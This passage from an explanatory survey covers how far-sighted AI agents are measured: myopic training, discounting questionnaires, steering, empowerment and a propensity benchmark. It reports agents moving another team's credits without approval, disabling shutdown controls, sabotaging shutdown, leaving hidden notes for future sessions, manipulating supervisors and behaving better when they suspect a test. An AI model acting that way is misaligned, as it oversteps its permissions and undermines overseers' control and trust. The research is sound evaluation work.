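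Another objection is that such a sacrifice would be pointless in ordinary next-token training. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so a model that predicts every token as well as possible also predicts the whole text as well as possible. The training text is fixed, and the model's guesses do not change what comes next. When the model is instead trained on scores for answers it writes itself, each token becomes part of the input for the following ones, so the model can influence its own later data, as the agents in Krueger's tests could.

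*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs* proposes giving language models the prisoner's dilemma test. The test was meant for learning algorithms, so the experimenter first has to convey the goal to the model. A prompt could do this, but a model that cooperated might only be imitating cooperative people. The post instead recommends training the model in the test environment with γ = 0, and says continued cooperation would be fairly strong evidence of danger. But a capable model might recognise the test, since the original paper is probably in its training data. The post also suggests using an invented language, so that the model has fewer examples to imitate. It reports no results.

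### Ngo's objection and the reply

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that short-sighted training has no clear safety benefit, even if it works as intended. To train a useful agent this way, a supervisor has to reward each action for its expected long-term value, as in MONA. The best way to predict those rewards may be to work out each action's long-term consequences, as an ordinary agent also needs to do.

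The two kinds of training can be mathematically equivalent because, as Pitis described, a change in horizon can be offset by a change in reward. In the original door example with γ = 0.9, an approval of 1.8 for B corresponds to an ordinary reward of 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0, which is B's original reward. Ngo concludes that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted thinking.

He also doubts that short-sighted training prevents manipulation. Suppose an agent is building a rocket in a simulation. To reward it for making the right bolts months before launch, the supervisor has to foresee the design in detail. A supervisor who can foresee that much might also foresee a manipulative argument in detail and find it convincing. A supervisor who can't is safer from manipulation but can't train the agent to build the rocket. If the supervisor instead waits for the outcome before giving the reward,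 the agent again gains from manipulating that outcome, as later happened in the loan experiment.

Defenders of short-sighted training largely accept that it may not produce short-sighted thinking, but argue that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in reward. An agent in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles because that earned points, but a person judging each move would not have approved. A flawed reward can make a long series of harmful actions worthwhile, whereas under approval the supervisor would have to favour each of those actions separately. Ngo answers that these judgements all depend on the same forecast of where the actions will lead, so they are not really separate.

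The Camera Dropbox experiments support the defenders when the overseer's forecast omits the unwanted strategy, since MONA stopped even a network that already blocked the camera. Short-sighted training can therefore remove a far-sighted habit, but this doesn't show how the agent thinks. The training works when the habit immediately lowers the agent's approval. An agent with long-term aims that behaves well throughout training loses no approval, so its aims could survive.

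## How an agent's regard for later options can be measured

The discount factor used in training does not fully determine how far-sighted an agent is, so researchers have to test the agent itself. Economists and psychologists measure people's patience by offering them a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and several research groups have given language models the same kind of choice.

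### Choices between sooner and later rewards

Experimenters turn the answers into a measurement by fitting a discount function to them. *EconEvals* (2025) uses a constant annual interest rate, which amounts to geometric discounting. At a rate of 5%, compounded continuously, $100 today is worth the same as $128 in five years. A model that prefers $120 in five years to $100 today therefore has a rate below 5%, and a model that prefers $100 today to $140 in five years has a rate above 5%.

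The test covers delays of one month, six months, one year and five years. It asks each question 20 times, reversing the order of the answer options half the time, and estimates a discount rate only for models whose answers are consistent enough. In a separate test, the prompt specifies which interest rate to use. If a model fails that test, its answers in the main test may reflect bad arithmetic instead of impatience.

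Other studies fit hyperbolic discounting with an adjustable rate k, dividing a reward d days away by 1 + kd. A higher k means more impatience. The agent that planned to wait for 18 and then took 10 had a k of 1. Their results conflict on whether models are more or less patient than people. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reports that every model it tested discounted the future more steeply than people do, with amounts up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues found the opposite in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), using a standard questionnaire of 27 choices. An earlier study measured a k of about 0.013 in ordinary people, which makes $100 in 30 days worth about $72 to them. The models had values between 0.0016 and 0.0025, which makes the same $100 worth $93 to $95.

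The two studies used different models, but the low values did not survive a closer test of the same models either. Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later amount, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the model changed its answer:

| | k from the questionnaire | Median k from the search | Questions where the answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.018 | 26 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | – | 0.037 | 10 of 27 |
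| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.057 | 8 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | – | 0.046 | 12 of 27 |

By this measure both models were less patient than people. These medians leave out the questions where no amount changed the answer. When Qwen3-4B reasoned first, it took $31 today over $620 in a week, which implies a k of at least 2.7, about 200 times the human figure. Other answers fit no single value of k. In some, a model argued for taking the money today and then answered "later". In another, Qwen3-8B, told to answer as a heroin user, chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once, and explained that this might help with impulse control.

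A fitted curve can also have the wrong shape. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, modelled the probability of choosing the later reward as

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and the premium is the percentage by which the later reward exceeds the sooner one. In normal discounting, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so the model needs a larger premium to accept a longer delay. Qwen3-4B needed a smaller one, even though it reasoned before answering. Qwen3-8B showed the normal pattern, with little discounting over short delays. Tak and colleagues also found that models often violate basic conditions of rational choice, such as transitivity, when they answer without reasoning. They regard economic tests of such models as ungrounded, because the tests assume stable preferences that the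 models may not have.

The prompt can also shift a model's answers. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measures how a model's choices differ between future-oriented and present-oriented prompts. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future. The patience measured in such a model may therefore be an effect of the prompt.

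Stronger models are more coherent, at least on one test. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 or more in ten years, and varied when the money was needed. If it was needed within one, two or five years, only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the larger sum in about half of these cases because it was choosing whichever option came first. When the experimenters swapped the order, it kept its answer in at most 6% of cases. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3 chose the sum that would arrive in time in 95% to 100% of cases.

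Even if a model's answers were stable and sensible, they would show little about its regard for later options. Once the model has chosen between $100 now and $120 next year, it has nothing more to decide and nothing to learn that could change its choice, so the question has no option value. The test can estimate how much weight a model gives to delayed rewards, which is one part of regard for later options, but it can't show whether the model would save a copy of a file in case somebody wanted it.

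### Changing time preference from inside the model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to find where time preference comes from in the model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. In one method, activation patching, they ran the model on two prompts with different deadlines and copied part of its internal activity from one run into the other. If copying a part changes the model's choice, that part has a causal role in the decision. The parts with the strongest effects were in the upper half of the network, layers 17 to 35, and one component of layer 24 stood out in several methods. A simple classifier distinguished short-term from long-term content with 99.2% accuracy using the activity in layer 26.

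They then added a fixed pattern of activity to push the model towards long-term or short-term answers, and this worked in both directions. At layer 22, it multiplied the odds of a long-term answer, relative to a short-term one, by about 3.4. In open-ended writing, the model moved from dealing with emergencies to discussing strategy. The effect was strongest in layers 19 to 22 and weak in layer 26, where the classifier was most accurate. Luo and colleagues' value probes showed a similar gap between what experimenters can read from a model and what drives its choice.

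This is better evidence than a questionnaire that something inside the model affects its choices about time, but Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the steering results only "suggestive". The experiments used one small model and one financial task, and a slightly stronger push made the model's writing worse. The region's activity also reflects how reliable a chain of reasoning has been, so it is not specific to time. The push may also have made the model more likely to write about the long term in general, and so to give long-term answers, without changing how it weighs delayed rewards against immediate ones.

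### Empowerment

Empowerment is a measure that does not use the reward. Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005 as the capacity of a channel from an agent's actions to what the agent later observes. Channel capacity is the most information that a channel, such as a telephone line, can carry. Here the action is the message sent, and the state that follows is the message received.

The amount of information that an action A carries about the next state S′ is their mutual information:

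I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty about the state in bits. The first term is the uncertainty before one knows the action, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Empowerment is the largest I(A; S′) the agent could achieve by varying how often it takes each action.

Suppose the agent can reliably reach n distinct outcomes, each by its own action. Knowing the action then removes all uncertainty, so H(S′ | A) is 0. H(S′) is largest when the outcomes are equally likely, at

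−n × (1/n) log₂(1/n) = log₂ n

The room with two doors therefore gives an empowerment of 1 bit, and a room with eight doors gives 3 bits. A second handle on the same door adds nothing, because it leads to the same outcome. Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. If the agent gets the wrong one of two doors 10% of the time, its empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits. If its actions make no difference to the outcome, its empowerment is 0.

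Like POWER, empowerment grows with the number of outcomes, but it has no upper limit and does not depend on the outcomes' value. If a room has two doors, with rewards of 2 and 0, adding a third raises empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, whether the new door gives a reward of 1.5, gives no reward or leads to a disaster.

### Estimating empowerment from text

Calculating empowerment requires the probability of each outcome after each action. In a small grid, one can count how often each outcome follows each action, but this fails for language-model agents because the same state can have many descriptions. For example, "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as two states. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) introduces an estimator called EELMA to avoid this problem.

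EELMA estimates what they call effective empowerment, which depends on the actions the agent in fact takes. For each step of a recorded run, it picks a random later state s* and estimates

log₂ [ P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s) ]

This measures, in bits, how much more likely the later state s* became after the agent took action a in state s. If an agent opens each of two doors half the time, choosing a door raises the probability of what is behind it from 1/2 to 1, which gives 1 bit. Effective empowerment is the average of this quantity over steps and later states. A discount factor γ sets how far ahead the later states tend to be.

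To estimate the ratio, EELMA turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar lists. It then trains networks to pick out the actual later state from among states taken from other runs. One score uses only the present description, and a second also uses the action. The difference between the two scores approximates the logarithm of the ratio. This method, known as InfoNCE, can be biased if the networks are given too few alternatives or are trained imperfectly.

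Song and colleagues compared EELMA with direct calculation in a five-by-five gridworld and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three rods. The rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 would mean that both methods put the states in the same order. This does not guarantee that the estimated number of bits is right. In the gridworld, an agent shut in by immovable boxes had very low empowerment. Empowerment was higher when there was an open route, and higher still when the agent could push the boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, it was higher with the discs spread across the rods than with all of them on one. When the experimenters reworded the descriptions, EELMA stayed close to its original estimates, while direct counting became much less accurate.

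Empowerment also rose and fell with success. As the experimenters added boxes or discs, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below the theoretical maximum, and so did their rewards. Song and colleagues also report a strong correlation between empowerment and task performance in web browsing and tool use. Earlier work gives some theoretical support for this link by showing that empowerment sets a lower bound on an agent's average discounted reward if rewards are spread uniformly over the possible states.

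But effective empowerment does not always rise with success. Suppose the task is to open whichever of two doors the prompt names, with each named half the time. An agent that follows the prompt opens both doors equally often, so its effective empowerment is 1 bit. An agent that ignores the prompt and picks at random also scores 1 bit, although it fails half the time. In a longer task, the random agent would tend to undo its own progress, so its early actions would have less influence on where it ended up. If the prompt always named the same door, a perfect agent would always take the same action and score 0. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the agents varied goals.

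Empowerment measures an agent's influence, not its preference for keeping options. An agent that takes B to get the reward of 2 behind one door ends up in the same room, with the same empowerment, as an agent that takes B because it likes having two doors. If a developer gives an agent access to more tools, its empowerment may rise without any change in what it values. To detect a preference for options, a tester would have to let the agent trade some reward for more options, or some options for more reward, and see what it did.

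### Tests of what agents choose to do

Propensity tests observe such choices to measure what a model tends to do when it has alternatives, whereas capability tests measure what it can do. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether language-model agents take forbidden shortcuts of the kinds expected from arguments about power-seeking, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown.

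In the benchmark, an agent carries out seven office-like tasks by typing commands. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget is running out. The agent can scale the service back and request an extension, or it can move credits from another team without approval. In another, a cost-control system is about to stop a training run. The agent can save the model and ask for more time, or it can disable the shutdown controls. The prompt never mentions the shortcut, so the agent has to discover it from the files and tools. Afterwards, a program checks what the agent changed, without relying on the reasons it gives.

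Ten models each did seven tasks in eight variants, three times per variant, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and no other model exceeded 6.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it, but with 168 runs each, their true rates could be as high as about 2%. Three of the tasks accounted for 85% of the cases.

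The rates for individual variants are more informative than the overall rate. Each variant has 210 runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give the counts for variants A and H, and the other rates below follow from the differences and the total they report.

| Variant | Policy on the shortcut | Took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| A: baseline | forbidden | 1.9% |
| B: the agent is monitored | forbidden | 2.9% |
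| C: vague policy | unclear | 6.7% |
| D: success is critical | forbidden | 1.9% |
| E: as D, with existential framing | forbidden | 1.4% |
| F: permission | permitted | 8.1% |
| G: permission, but the shortcut is useless | permitted | 0.5% |
| H: the official procedure is blocked | forbidden | 17.6% |

These comparisons help separate a model's propensity from its reading of the instructions. In earlier experiments, models often sabotaged their own shutdown, but a later analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions. Between A and C, the rate more than triples when the policy is vague, so some models treat a shortcut as acceptable if nobody has clearly ruled it out. If researchers had tested only the vague version, they would have mistaken this for a willingness to break rules.

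The agent is allowed to use the shortcut in both F and G, but the shortcut helps in only one of them. Agents used it in 8.1% of runs when it helped and 0.5% when it didn't, so the models were not just trying every command they found. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, because it left the shortcut as the only way to complete the task. In this variant of the budget task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

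A model might still have overlooked a rule that was clearly written. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records and confirmed a shortcut aimed at the task in 83 of the 86 cases. The agent had tried the official procedure first in 74 of these, and in 69 it had opened the policy, or another document stating the limits, before acting. Opening a document doesn't prove that a model understood it. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models repeated variant H on the three tasks with the most shortcuts and took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. With a reminder of the policy, they took it in 4 of 18. The models may therefore have lost track of the rule in some of the original cases, but this is a hard way to explain the four shortcuts they took after a reminder.

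The 86 cases include 18 from variants F and G, where the agent had permission. Excluding those variants and the vague one leaves 54 cases in 1,050 runs, also 5.1%. Excluding H as well lowers the rate to 2.0%. How often models break a clear rule therefore depends heavily on how often the tester blocks the permitted route, and a single overall rate is a poor guide to how a model would behave in ordinary use.

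Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Only 11 of the 1,680 records showed explicit suspicion, but a model could suspect a test without writing that down.

The benchmark has two gaps as a measure of regard for later options. First, in most tasks the shortcut helps to finish the present job, so even an agent that cared about nothing afterwards would have a reason to take it. One task comes closer to measuring this regard, because its shortcut is to leave hidden notes for future sessions. Second, the benchmark detects only one kind of error, so an agent that deleted every backup and never kept anything for later could still get zero, the best possible score.

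### Pricing an option

A measure that distinguishes neglect from excessive regard needs cases where keeping an option is correct and cases where it is a mistake. That requires a price. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, derive one for an agent that can pay to keep access to old records. The net value of keeping access is

E[max(G − c, 0)] − c₀

where c₀ is the cost of keeping the records available, c is the cost of reading them later, and G is how much reading them would improve the agent's decision. The agent learns what it has to decide before it chooses whether to read, so it reads only when G exceeds c. This is Arrow and Fisher's option value with costs attached.

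In their example, an agent is managing linked projects, and an archived receipt shows whether an earlier audit is still valid. Reading the receipt is worth 3/8 if another project is complete, because the receipt then also decides whether a joint release can go ahead, and 1/8 if it is not, with both cases equally likely. Reading subtracts 1/4 from the agent's reward, and keeping access subtracts 1/32. An agent that reads only when the other project is complete gains an average of half of 3/8 − 1/4, which is 1/16, or 1/32 after the deduction for access. If it reads every time, the average benefit of 1/4 equals the deduction for reading, so it ends up 1/32 worse off than if it had never kept access. As with the doors, the option's value depends on how the agent will use it.

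A simple test, which is illustrative and not an existing benchmark, uses the same formula. Suppose keeping an option lowers the agent's reward by 1, and using it later adds 10 if the agent turns out to need it and nothing otherwise. If the chance of needing it is p, keeping the option changes expected reward by 10p − 1, so the agent should keep it when p is above 10%. Keeping it raises reward by 1 on average when p is 20% and lowers it by 0.5 when p is 5%.

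| Agent | Average result at 20% | Average result at 5% | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps at 20%, drops at 5% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always keeps | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always drops | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that always drops the option neglects its later options, and one that always keeps it overvalues them. The test needs both probabilities because an agent that always keeps the option makes no mistakes at 20%, and one that always drops it makes none at 5%. The average over both probabilities shows that an agent made mistakes, but not whether it neglected or overvalued its later options.

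By testing more probabilities, a tester could find the lowest one at which an agent keeps the option. An agent that keeps it only at 25% or above acts as though the option were worth 4 instead of 10, while an agent that keeps it from 4% acts as though it were worth 25. Subtracting the correct threshold of 10% from the agent's threshold would give a measure of neglect, with negative values showing that the agent overvalues the option.

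Before attributing a wrong threshold to neglect of later options, the tester would have to rule out other explanations. Suppose the need arises ten steps later and the agent's discount factor is 0.9. The later benefit of 10 is then worth about 3.5 to the agent, so it should drop the option if the chance of need is below 29%. An agent that expects to use the option properly only half the time should also have a higher threshold, of 20%. An agent may have the wrong probability in mind, so the test should state the probability and check that the agent can repeat it. Both the cost and the later benefit must count towards the agent's objective, or dropping the option would not be a mistake by its own standard.

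The test would also have to vary whose option the action preserves. Saving a copy of a user's file and keeping a password after the job is finished could use the same resources, be equally likely to prove useful and benefit the task equally. If an agent keeps the password when there is a 5% chance of needing it but doesn't save the copy when there is a 20% chance, an average over the two could be close to correct and hide both errors.
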